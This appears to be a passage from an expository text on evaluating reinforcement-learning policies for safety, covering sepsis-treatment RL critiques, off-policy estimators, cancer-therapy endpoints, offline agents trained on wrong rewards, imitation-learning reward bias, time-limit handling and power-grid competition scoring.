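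Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system. They used 5,366 patients who had all received both kinds of drug, and modelled decisions every hour instead of every four hours. Their best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, corresponding to about 30% mortality, while 40% of the patients had died. Yet for one patient with dangerously low blood pressure, it recommended no treatment for several hours. Komorowski and colleagues fairly object that this was a different model trained on a different group, and that one hand-picked patient proves little. A zero-drug baseline also can't be evaluated on this group, since every patient received drugs.

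The two sides also disagree about reward. Jeter and colleagues want to give the system some reward for restoring blood pressure, so that it learns when patients need vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues reply that 90-day survival is what matters to patients, and that improving short-term measurements has sometimes worsened survival in clinical trials. They describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needs prospective testing and is far from ready to recommend doses at the bedside.

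### Mortality where doctors followed the advice

The developers also offered as evidence a plot of mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the system recommended. Low mortality where the two doses agree seems to support the recommendation, but Jeter and colleagues warn that patients who received much more than the recommended dose may have been sicker to begin with.

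In an invented example, three groups of equal size receive 0, 1 and 2 units of a drug that has no effect. Doctors give more to sicker patients, so the groups' mortality rates are 10%, 20% and 40%. The table compares a rule that never recommends the drug with one that recommends 0, 1 or 2 units at random.

| Dose given minus dose recommended | Mortality, never-treat rule | Mortality, random rule |
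|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | 10% |
| −1 | – | 15% |
| 0 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |

Mortality is lowest among patients whose doctors followed the never-treat rule, and it rises with the dose given. A researcher could take this as evidence for withholding the drug, although the drug has no effect. The same comparison doesn't support the random rule, because mortality is lowest among patients who received much less of the drug than that rule recommended.

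Severity alone more easily explains rising mortality on the right of such a plot, where patients received more than the recommended dose, than on the left, where they received less. For fluids in MIMIC-III, the AI Clinician's curve rose on both sides. In the larger eRI database, from Philips, mortality hardly changed when patients received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended. That leaves only the rise on the right, which could occur because sicker patients receive more fluid. Komorowski and colleagues respond that the MIMIC-III curves are noisier because they come from far fewer patients, and that existing trials leave it unclear whether giving less fluid does harm.

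They also acknowledge a flaw in the horizontal axis, which averages the dose difference over a patient's stay. A patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little therefore counts as having received the recommended dose. Their second set of plots adds up the absolute differences instead, which removes the cancellation but not the effect of severity. Plotting the same curve for a no-treatment rule would show how much of the pattern severity can produce.

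### 17,000 evaluations with random policies included

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much the results of such studies depend on the choice of metric, reward and baseline, using more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data from MIMIC-III. They kept the AI Clinician's 25 actions and four-hour steps but used 46 measurements directly instead of grouping patients into states. They also changed the outcome from 90-day mortality to death in hospital, to tie it more closely to the treatment. A patient who dies a week after discharge therefore counts as a survivor, much as an episode truncated before a failure counts as survived.

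In some combinations of evaluation method and reward, a random policy beat the RL algorithms. Luo and colleagues complain that many earlier studies left out "naive" and supervised-learning baselines. Their naive baselines include random policies, so "naive" means something different here than it does in the robot experiments. A supervised baseline learns to predict what the doctor did. If an RL policy scores no better than this baseline, reinforcement learning has produced no measurable improvement over copying the doctor.

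Different evaluation methods can give a random policy very different scores. Under weighted importance sampling (WIS), a policy that chooses uniformly among 25 doses has a probability of 0.04 for each. Suppose doctors give the usual dose 95% of the time and a particular unusual dose 1% of the time. Each usual dose multiplies a patient's weight by 0.04/0.95 ≈ 0.042, while each unusual dose multiplies it by 4, which is 95 times as much. If stays are equally long, a patient with three unusual doses counts as much as about 857,000 patients with none. The random policy's score then depends on whether a few patients who received unusual doses survived. Some studies cap the weights, which spreads the influence across more patients and can change the score completely.

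The direct method trains a model to predict the return after each action in each state, then averages the predictions over the actions the tested policy would take. In Luo and colleagues' version, the model predicts the return under the doctors' policy. This version therefore evaluates a random policy as if it chose one dose at random and the doctors chose the rest, which may do little harm over 14 decisions. Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights and can correct some of the errors of each.

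Studies also use different rewards. Some reward only survival, while others also reward improvements in clinical risk scores and give those improvements different weights. An algorithm can perform best under one combination of metric and reward and do worse than a random policy under another, so a study that reports only one metric and one reward cannot show that its ranking would hold if either changed.

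### Simple policies in the sepsis studies of 2026

*Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) tests its learned policies on simulated sepsis patients built from MIMIC-III, where they beat a random policy that chooses uniformly among nine treatments. The paper concludes that the algorithms learned useful structure from the records. That conclusion is reasonable, but a random policy is easy to beat if it often gives strong doses to patients who need none, and a constant low dose might beat it too. The experiment also multiplies rewards by 0.7 for each four-hour step of delay, so a reward a day later counts for only 12% of its value, and success in the experiment has little to do with 90-day survival.

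*Learning from the Unseen* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate policies when some actions are hidden, focuses on fixed rules. It compares always giving IV fluid, never giving it, and giving it when the patient's SOFA score is at least 3. SOFA measures organ failure, and lower values are better. The estimates were 62.10 for always giving fluid, 65.92 for the SOFA rule and 68.63 for never giving it. The 95% confidence interval for always giving fluid, 60.16 to 64.04, does not overlap the intervals for the other two rules.

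Withholding treatment ranked last in this study, but did better than the doctors in the AI Clinician's figure. These results don't contradict each other, because the outcomes, estimators and patient groups all differ. The analysis covers 500 stays with complete observations over 20 decision stages, so it presumably excludes patients who died or recovered before completing all 20. If one policy causes more early deaths, we can't detect that from these data, just as we couldn't see the Fast agent's deaths in the constructed task when we averaged only over survivors.

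Records can also mislead an agent about when to stop treatment. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, and the records do not label these decisions. Across studies, doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died in intensive care. An agent that imitates the records may therefore learn to reduce vasopressors when a patient with dangerously low blood pressure needs more of them.

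Standard evaluation by prediction error does not detect this, because the agent correctly predicts what the doctors did. The paper proposes counterfactual clinical audits to find such behaviour. A simple test of this kind would be to lower an invented patient's blood pressure, change nothing else, and check that the recommended dose does not fall.

Comfort care biases a survival estimate in the opposite direction from the zero-drug example. Patients who never receive vasopressors tend to be healthier than average, but those whose vasopressors are stopped for comfort care may already be dying. The same records can therefore make never starting a drug look safe and stopping it look deadly, even if neither choice affects survival.

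### An endpoint that rewards withholding treatment

An experimenter with simulated patients can run any baseline directly and does not need off-policy evaluation. The result still depends on what counts as a bad outcome, as a study of prostate cancer shows. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, simulate treatment with abiraterone, a drug that holds back drug-sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones. If S and R are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells and u is 1 while the patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise, the model is

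$$\frac{dS}{d\tau}=r_S S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right),\qquad \frac{dR}{d\tau}=r_R R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here κ is the number of cells the body can support, r_S and r_R are the growth rates of sensitive and resistant cells, and τ is time in days. The values fitted to 32 patients are λ = 0.95 and α = 6, so the drug cuts the capacity for sensitive cells by 95%, and each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones as much as six resistant cells would. Resistant cells cannot multiply while sensitive cells fill at least a sixth of the capacity. Continuous treatment pushes the sensitive cells well below that level, and the resistant ones take over.

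Adaptive therapy pauses the drug to preserve drug-sensitive cells. The existing rule, AT50, stops treatment when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, falls below half its original value, and resumes it when PSA returns to the original value. In a pilot trial with 17 patients, the median time until the cancer progressed was more than twice as long as for patients on continuous treatment.

Xie and colleagues trained a policy to decide once a month whether to give the drug, over 65 months. Every policy had to treat the patient at the start and whenever PSA was at or above its original value. Under their main definition, the cancer has progressed when the tumour is at least 20% larger than at the start, whether or not the patient is on the drug. The results for 1,000 simulated patients were:

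| Policy | Mean months without progression | Patients harmed | Patients helped | No progression by month 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | – | – | 2.7% |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 28.4% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Learned policy | 50.35 | 0.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

An alternative definition counts progression only if the tumour is above the limit and still growing while the patient is on the drug. Under this definition, a rule that withholds treatment whenever permitted reaches 53.79 months, as do three separately trained policies. AT50 reaches 52.60 months.

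The alternative endpoint makes withholding treatment attractive because growth during a break never counts. If a tumour grows too large off the drug but shrinks once treatment resumes, it doesn't count as having progressed. The sensitive cells that grew during the break also suppress the resistant ones. Long breaks therefore delay the point at which the drug stops working, and this endpoint records only that point.

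This means the endpoint cannot show whether a policy adapts well to PSA. A fixed rule that treats only when forced scores the same as the learned policies, which suggests that they learned the same behaviour. The endpoint also leaves out harm from growth during breaks in treatment. Switching to it from the main definition adds 23 months to AT50's result, although the rule treats the same simulated patients in the same way. The result for continuous treatment stays at 15.81 because those patients have no breaks.

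At the fitted growth rate, a small tumour of sensitive cells can grow by almost 79% in the four weeks between visits without the drug. It can be slightly below its original size at one visit, so that treatment is not compulsory, and far above the 20% limit at the next. The alternative endpoint therefore cannot support a claim that a policy kept the tumour small, though it may still suit a study of when a drug stops working.

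### Patients harmed by a policy with a better average

AT50 nearly doubles the mean under the main definition but leaves more than a quarter of patients worse off. Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the cancer progresses more than three months sooner than under continuous treatment, and as helped if more than three months later. They can make this comparison because the simulator can run each patient under both treatments. In a clinical trial, each patient receives only one treatment, so researchers can compare group averages but can't identify who would have done better on the other.

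The time limit also affects the means in the table, because patients without progression by month 65 count as having exactly 65 months. Among patients whose cancer did progress, the mean is about 12.5 months under AT50, 14.4 under continuous treatment and 27 under the learned policy. These figures do not measure the effect of treatment, because the groups contain different patients. AT50's overall mean combines the third of patients who reach the end of the study without progression with a larger group who progress quite early.

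AT50 most often harms patients who start with few resistant cells. It harms 39.9% of patients in the third with the lowest initial share of resistant cells, compared with 10.8% in the third with the highest. Part of this difference follows from how harm is defined. Patients with few resistant cells go almost 24 months without progression on continuous treatment, so they have many progression-free months to lose. A patient who would progress within three months on continuous treatment cannot count as harmed.

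Continuous treatment is also a useful baseline when conditions change. With random errors of up to about 20% in measured PSA, the learned policy's mean falls from 50.35 to 32.96 months and its harm rate rises from 0.2% to 14.4%. AT50 falls to 16.46 months and harms 43.8% of patients. Continuous treatment ignores PSA, so it stays at 15.81 months, leaving AT50 with almost no average advantage over it. A policy trained with such errors does much better, averaging 44.49 months with a harm rate of 2.0%.

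In a harsher test, an adversary sets the tumour's competition and growth rates each month, choosing from 32 combinations to make the policy perform as badly as possible. The original learned policy then averages 17.46 months, while AT50 averages 11.65, less than the 12.72 months of continuous treatment. Training against a weaker adversary raises the learned policy's average to as much as 25.08 months. All these figures come from variations on one tumour model fitted to 32 patients, so they test whether a policy still works when the model's parameters are wrong, but not whether the model correctly describes how the two kinds of cell compete.

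### Harm between measurements

The harm rates compare policies by when the tumour passes a limit, but in intensive care it also matters how a dangerous measurement changes over time. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which simulated patients change continuously and the policy may intervene at irregular intervals. For sepsis, the reward depends on the SOFA score and penalises vasopressor use. The benchmark separately reports blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, as a measure of safety. This separates treatment effect from danger, as Safety Gym separates reward from cost.

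One number is not enough to describe how dangerous a lactate curve is. Suppose the safe level is 2 mmol/L, and three policies exceed it as follows:

| Policy | Hours above 2 mmol/L | Peak | Total excess (mmol/L × hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2.5 mmol/L for 10 hours | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B: 6 mmol/L for 2 hours | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C: 3 mmol/L for 4 hours | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Policy B is safest by duration, A by peak and C by total excess. All three patients could end with the same SOFA score, in which case treatment effect would not distinguish the policies. The choice of measure depends on whether a brief, severe excess does more damage than a long, mild one. This is a medical question, and the experimenter should answer it before seeing which policy each measure ranks safest.

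The measured duration and peak also depend on the time between readings. If readings are four hours apart, policy B's two-hour rise can fall entirely between two of them and go unrecorded. Jeter and colleagues raised a similar objection to the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover under vasopressors within one step, and the summary then shows normal pressure and no apparent reason for the drug.

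Wang and colleagues use simulated patients to calculate what happens between readings. They combine physiological equations with a neural network and train a separate model on each patient's record. The network has to predict responses to doses the patient may never have received, and running the policy in the simulator will not reveal errors in those predictions. Random and no-treatment baselines are easy to run in the simulator, but their results are only as reliable as its predictions for patients treated in ways doctors would never have chosen.

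## Offline learning with wrong rewards: when the data and the episode ending do the work

In offline RL, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, as the AI Clinician did from hospital records. Other policies produced the data, and the agent takes no actions during training. Each entry contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

Random and constant baselines replace the agent's policy. Another control keeps the learning algorithm but replaces its reward with a constant or random numbers. If the retrained agent is just as safe as the original, the algorithm did not need the original reward to produce a safe agent.

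### Walking robots trained on wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran this control in a study of about 16,000 trained agents. Three of their tasks use simulated robots that should move forward as fast as possible. Hopper has one leg and walker2d has two, and their episodes end early if the robot falls. Halfcheetah's episodes cannot end early, so they all last 1,000 steps, which is also the limit for the other two.

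The datasets come from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. A "random" dataset comes from a random policy and a "medium" one from a partly trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains the varied experience gathered while training such a policy, and "medium-expert" combines medium and expert data.

Li and colleagues trained agents on the true reward and on three wrong ones: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table gives results for one algorithm, ATAC. The scores measure true reward, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the data and uses no reward.

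| Dataset | Data | Cloning | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
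| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, ATAC scored higher when trained with each wrong reward than with the true one. It also stayed upright longer, averaging more than 997 steps per episode with each wrong reward and 808 with the true one. The agent trained with the true reward scored about 12% more per step than the one trained with zero reward, so it may have hopped faster and fallen sooner as a result.

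Li and colleagues had also removed the steps in which the robot falls when they made the wrong-reward datasets. The column "true reward, falls removed" shows the effect of this removal alone. On hopper-random, it raised the true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of the apparent advantage of a zero reward.

This column also shows that removing the falls was enough to ruin the performance of CQL, another offline algorithm, on walker2d-medium, whatever the reward. With the true reward, its score dropped from 81.4 to 2.1 when the falls were removed. Its score of 2.0 with a zero reward is therefore not good evidence that it depends strongly on reward.

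The true reward also had some influence on the wrong-reward agents. For most algorithms, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and reward, kept the one with the best true score in the simulator, and then trained ten new agents with that setting. The results show that an agent can learn a good policy without the true reward in its data, but someone with no access to the true reward could not have chosen the settings this way.

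### Why staying within the data keeps the robot upright

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a property of the algorithms combined with a property of the data. An offline agent cannot try actions, so if it overestimates the value of one that never appears in the data, no later experience will correct the mistake. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, meaning they give low values to actions that the data do not cover or that later lead to situations the data do not cover.

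Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, provided that the data cover what the best policy would do:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[\mu(s_t,a_t)=0]\right]\le 0.$$

Here r̃ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and μ(s, a) is the probability of finding action a in state s in the data. The discount factor γ, 0.99 in these experiments, reduces the weight of a reward by 1% for each step of delay. The formula has the same form as constrained RL with a cost limit of zero, where the cost counts departures from the data. Li and colleagues call the resulting behaviour a "survival instinct", although the agent is only avoiding situations missing from its dataset.

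In the hopper data, the recording stops when the robot falls. With the falls themselves missing from the data, a policy that is about to fall soon reaches a state with no recorded continuation. Long episodes contain examples of how to keep going, and they make up more of the data, since an episode of 1,000 steps contributes ten times as many entries as one of 100. They also have the highest returns in most of the hopper and walker2d datasets. A policy that stays within the data therefore stays upright, and in hopper-medium it also hops forward.

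Pessimism about what lies outside the data can outweigh a misleading reward. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Staying within the data forever is then worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. The ten steps before a fall total only about −9.6, so falling looks better if the agent assumes that nothing happens afterwards. For rewards no lower than −1, ATAC's settings allow value estimates down to −200. If the agent assigns −200 to the unknown after the fall, falling is worth −9.6 − 0.904 × 200 ≈ −190, so staying upright is better. Mild pessimism would not be enough, because the agent prefers falling if it values the unknown above −100.

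Behaviour cloning copies actions without looking ahead to their consequences. It copies them from short episodes as well as long ones, including actions that led to a fall.

### Where the effect fails

The effect should fail when a policy can stay within the data without doing the task. All halfcheetah episodes have the same length, so the ending doesn't indicate quality. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the wrong rewards reduced ATAC's score from 91.5 to between 41.0 and 46.4, below the data's average.

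Varied data also weaken the effect. On hopper-medium-replay, another pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, scored only 31.0 with the reversed reward, although every test episode lasted the full 1,000 steps. A hopper that stands still would score about the same, as the reward formula below shows, so the agent had a perfect survival rate but made little or no progress.

Data from an expert have the opposite effect, because an agent can hardly stay within them without acting like the expert. On halfcheetah-expert, ATAC scored 92.4 with a zero reward and 94.0 with the true one. Cloning alone scored 92.9, so good performance with a wrong reward is much less surprising there.

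Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data because leaving them in could also eliminate the effect. The data would then include the absorbing state that follows a fall, so an agent could stay within the data by falling.

Li and colleagues exploited the same fact in 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as pushing objects and opening doors. They made success terminate the episode, while failures timed out after 500 steps. In the data, success therefore appeared to continue forever, while failure did not. When the task was to insert a peg, ATAC succeeded in 82% of test episodes with the true reward, 88% with zero reward, 83% with random rewards and 92% with reversed rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. The true reward had been rescaled to lie between −1 and 0, so the reversed reward gave the robot more reward for delaying success, yet it still learned to succeed. In the original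 Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally lack this bias.

If the data mainly contain unwanted behaviour, however, pessimism keeps the agent close to it, and even the correct reward may not help.

### Removing unsafe steps from the data

Li and colleagues also tested whether pessimism could replace an explicit safety constraint. They removed every step with a cost from 16 Safety-Gymnasium datasets, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the remaining data without a cost signal or cost limit. If the remaining data cover only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, the theory predicts that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will rarely enter an unsafe state.

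An agent counted as safe if its average episode cost was at most 34.29. ATAC met this limit on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. Li and colleagues compared them with the best specialised algorithm on each task from an earlier benchmark, which met the limit on seven. The simple filter therefore did about as well as the specialised methods, even though those were picked task by task. Li and colleagues also chose ATAC's and PSPI's settings based on their results, with only three training runs per setting.

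On the four tasks that reward circling near a boundary, both algorithms were far from safe. ATAC's cost on the easier car version was 5.5 times the limit, or about 189 unsafe steps per episode. Li and colleagues suggest that these datasets make a safe policy hard to learn, since other algorithms also did poorly on them.

All of these experiments used the true task reward. They show that filtering can produce fairly safe agents, but without a run on zero reward, we can't tell how much of the safety came from the data alone. The method also needs cost labels to identify which steps to remove.

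### Reward sign when death ends the episode

An agent that learns by acting can also appear to have learned safety from a reward that contains no information about safety. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. The paper examines GAIL, a method in which a classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent receives a reward for actions that resemble the expert's.

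One common version of this reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive. Another, log D, is always negative. In both, the reward after termination is implicitly 0. Suppose an untrained discriminator gives D = 0.5 for everything, so that every step earns 0.693 in the positive version and −0.693 in the negative one. The sign then decides whether falling pays, as it did for the delivery robot that gained or lost a point per step. If a robot can survive 1,000 steps or fall at step 100, its returns are

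$$\begin{aligned}\text{positive, survive:}\quad &1000\times 0.693=693\\ \text{positive, fall:}\quad &100\times 0.693\approx 69\\ \text{negative, survive:}\quad &1000\times(-0.693)=-693\\ \text{negative, fall:}\quad &100\times(-0.693)\approx-69.\end{aligned}$$

Neither version contains any information about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive version with a discriminator fixed at 0.5. Without any demonstrations, the hopper reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and beat behaviour cloning. A researcher who saw only the return could have concluded that the discriminator taught the hopper to balance.

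A positive reward causes trouble when a good episode should end quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert who goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, and a second agent who returns to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator would give D = 1/2 for the step from state 1 to state 2 and D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, which correspond to rewards of 0.69 and 1.10 in natural logarithms. The reward for going back would be near 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the agent earns more by delaying success. In an experiment with a robot arm that had to reach or push blocks, an agent with the positive reward failed completely, despite having 600 human demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same problem of agents looping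 to collect reward.

Allowing both positive and negative rewards does not fully solve this. AIRL, a related method, allows both, but early in training its discriminator easily tells the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative. The agent may then learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the state after termination. If that state earns the same constant c as every other state, each episode is worth c/(1 − γ) whenever it ends, so the constant no longer favours survival or death. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that this correction makes a finite task infinite and requires extra software to add the terminal states.

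The same reward can therefore have opposite effects in online and offline learning. Under the reversed hopper reward, a robot that stands upright loses about a point per step, so an online agent would score higher by falling. ATAC, trained offline on hopper-medium with the same reward, stayed upright for almost the whole episode.

### Bonuses for staying alive

Many walking tasks pay for survival explicitly. Li and colleagues give the hopper's true reward as

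$$r=\mathbf 1[\text{alive}]+\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t}-0.001\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2,$$

where Δx/Δt is forward speed and τ is the force applied at the joints. A hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's return. This is also roughly what the hopper with the untrained discriminator earned, so that robot may have learned only to stand.

Because the return combines reward for progress with a bonus for survival, robots that behave very differently can have the same return. If the bonus is 1 point per step and episodes last at most 1,000 steps, a robot that earns 2 points per step for speed and falls at step 500 has a return of 1,500, as does one that earns 0.5 points per step for speed and never falls. Publishing the mean episode length and distance travelled alongside the return would distinguish them.

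The size of the bonus can also change which agent has the highest mean return. In the constructed task, Fast had a higher mean return than Careful without a bonus, but Careful began more than twice as many steps. A bonus of 1 point per step gives mean returns of 151.8 for Fast and 190.4 for Careful. Careful ranks above Fast with any bonus over about 0.26, and Stay, the agent that does nothing, ranks highest with any bonus over about 20. A bonus for staying alive is thus another form of the penalty for death, and its size is just as hard to justify.

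### Time limits treated as deaths

The way a program handles the end of an episode also affects what the agent learns about survival. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. After moving to state s′ with reward r, they adjust the estimate towards

$$y=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the episode terminated}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

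where v̂(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Pardo and colleagues show what goes wrong if a program uses the top line when a time limit truncates an episode. The agent then learns that its future reward stops there, even if the real task continues.

Take a robot that earns 1 point per step, never falls, and is always in what looks like the same state. With γ = 0.99, the true value of that state is 100. If the program treats a limit of 300 steps as termination, the robot seems to face a 1 in 300 chance of dying at every step. The estimate settles at

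$$\hat v=\frac{1}{1-0.99\times\frac{299}{300}}\approx 75.$$

This error makes the agent underestimate real danger. An action that adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a fall reduces expected future reward by about 2 points at the true value, but by only 1.5 at the distorted one. If the risky action offered 1.7 extra points of reward, the agent would wrongly choose it.

Pardo and colleagues corrected the calculation by including the estimated value of the next state when a time limit, rather than the environment, ended the episode. With this change, a hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the time limit. It also notes that researchers often don't document this choice.

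If the task really ends at the limit, using the top line is correct, but the agent needs to see how much time remains. Without a clock, it receives conflicting values for states that look the same. In one of Pardo and colleagues' gridworlds with three-step episodes, such an agent heads for a goal even when it has too little time to reach it. As a side effect of having a clock, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end of 300-step episodes, in a position that would have led to a fall, though the episode would still count as survived. Without the clock and with no discounting, the hopper sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for being alive.

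Current software can still mishandle the end of an episode in a less obvious way, by using the next value in memory after truncation. That value belongs to the start of the next episode, so the program would credit an agent close to disaster with the value of a new episode's starting state. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for these calculations on graphics processors, avoids this error by using a value of zero after termination and a separately supplied value after truncation.

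### Retraining with a constant reward

An experimenter should retrain an agent with the reward replaced by a constant before crediting the agent's safety to its objective. The data, the episode endings and the treatment of time limits must stay the same, or the control will change several things at once, as removing the falls did. Li and colleagues recommend training offline agents on wrong rewards for a similar reason, to separate the effect of maximising return from the effect of the data.

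The control should report survival as well as return, because the reward may matter for only one of them. On hopper-medium-replay with the falls removed, replacing the true reward with zero reduced ATAC's score from 99.4 to 65.7 but shortened its episodes only slightly, from 1,000 steps to 905. The robot therefore needed the true reward for much of its forward progress but could mostly stay upright without it.

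Li and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour. If J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are true returns after training on zero, random and reversed rewards, the measure is

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{reversed}}),\,0\}}.$$

With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give about 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. A high value suggests that the benchmark is a poor test of whether an algorithm uses its reward. The value depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as the dataset.

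The choice of constant also depends on whether the agent learns offline or online. Zero is a natural choice for a pessimistic offline agent. An online agent has nothing to learn from a reward of zero, so its behaviour mostly reflects its starting policy. If death ends the episode and the reward afterwards is 0, a constant of +1 trains the online agent only to prolong the episode. If that agent survives as often as one trained on the full reward, the full reward has not measurably improved survival over the constant. A run with −1 then shows whether the safety disappears when dying early gives a higher return.

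The control also helps test learned rewards. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) learn a reward from comparisons between pairs of robot trajectories and then use it for offline RL. They include runs with zero reward and with the true reward to provide reference scores. The zero-reward run matters most on datasets like hopper-medium, where an agent can perform well even if the learned reward is useless.

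## Power grids and simulated driving: one score for progress and survival

The hopper's return adds a survival bonus to a reward for speed, so two very different robots can earn the same total. Competition organisers deliberately combine survival and performance because they need one number per entrant to rank them. A power grid competition and a simulated driving competition use different formulas to do this.

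RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, was the main organiser of the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, held every year from 2019 to 2023. An agent controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. If a line carries too much power for too long, it disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. The episode terminates in a blackout when some customers lose their supply or the grid splits into parts. To prevent this, the agent can reroute power at almost no cost by switching lines and regrouping the connections at a substation. It can also pay power stations to change their output.

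*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) is the organisers' account of the edition held at the NeurIPS 2020 conference, which used 24 week-long test scenarios of 2,016 steps each. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the share of renewable energy differed from the shares in the training data.

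### The scoring rule and its anchor points

The organisers first calculate what each episode costs. The competition page, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), gives the cost of an episode e that ends at step t_end of a scenario with T steps as

$$c(e)=\sum_{t\le t_{\text{end}}}\bigl(c_{\text{losses}}(t)+c_{\text{redispatch}}(t)\bigr)+\sum_{t_{\text{end}}<t\le T}\beta\,p(t)\,\mathrm{Load}(t).$$

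The first sum is the cost of energy lost as heat in the lines plus the payments to power stations. The second is the cost of a blackout, calculated as all the demand in the rest of the scenario multiplied by the market price p(t) and a factor β greater than 1. Real blackouts end sooner, but the organisers wanted a heavy penalty for failure. Demand is far larger than losses, so an early blackout outweighs any saving in operating costs.

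These costs can run to billions of dollars and vary between scenarios, so the organisers convert the cost of each scenario into a score:

| Result in one scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| Blackout at the start | −100 |
| Same cost as doing nothing | 0 |
| Scenario completed | 80 |
| Scenario completed, with a further 20% cut in operating cost | 100 |

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores* interpolates linearly between these anchor points. An entrant's final score is the average over the 24 scenarios.

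If demand is constant and operating costs are negligible, the score depends only on when the blackout happens. Suppose the scenario has N steps, the do-nothing agent fails at step n₀, and the agent under test survives n steps. Its score is then approximately

$$s(n)=\begin{cases}-100\left(1-\dfrac{n}{n_0}\right)& \text{if } n\le n_0\\[8pt] 80\,\dfrac{n-n_0}{N-n_0}& \text{if } n_0<n\le N.\end{cases}$$

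According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), a single blackout ruled out winning the first competition, so participants concentrated on survival and most of their agents took few actions. The 2020 scale instead gives partial credit for surviving longer and reserves 20 points for running the grid cheaply. No entrant won those 20 points, so in practice the combined score measured survival.

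### How much survival is free

A do-nothing agent takes no action on the grid. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) measured how long this agent and several others survived in the test environment of the 2022 competition, with 20 random seeds. The others included a greedy agent, which simulates its available actions one step ahead and picks the best, and two more elaborate agents, SeniorFix and TopoAgent.

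| Agent | Mean score | Median steps survived | Median of the scenario medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 | 383 |
| Greedy | 37.91 | 1,014 | 1,280 |
| SeniorFix | 39.40 | 1,026 | 1,468 |
| TopoAgent | 41.26 | 1,232 | 1,436 |

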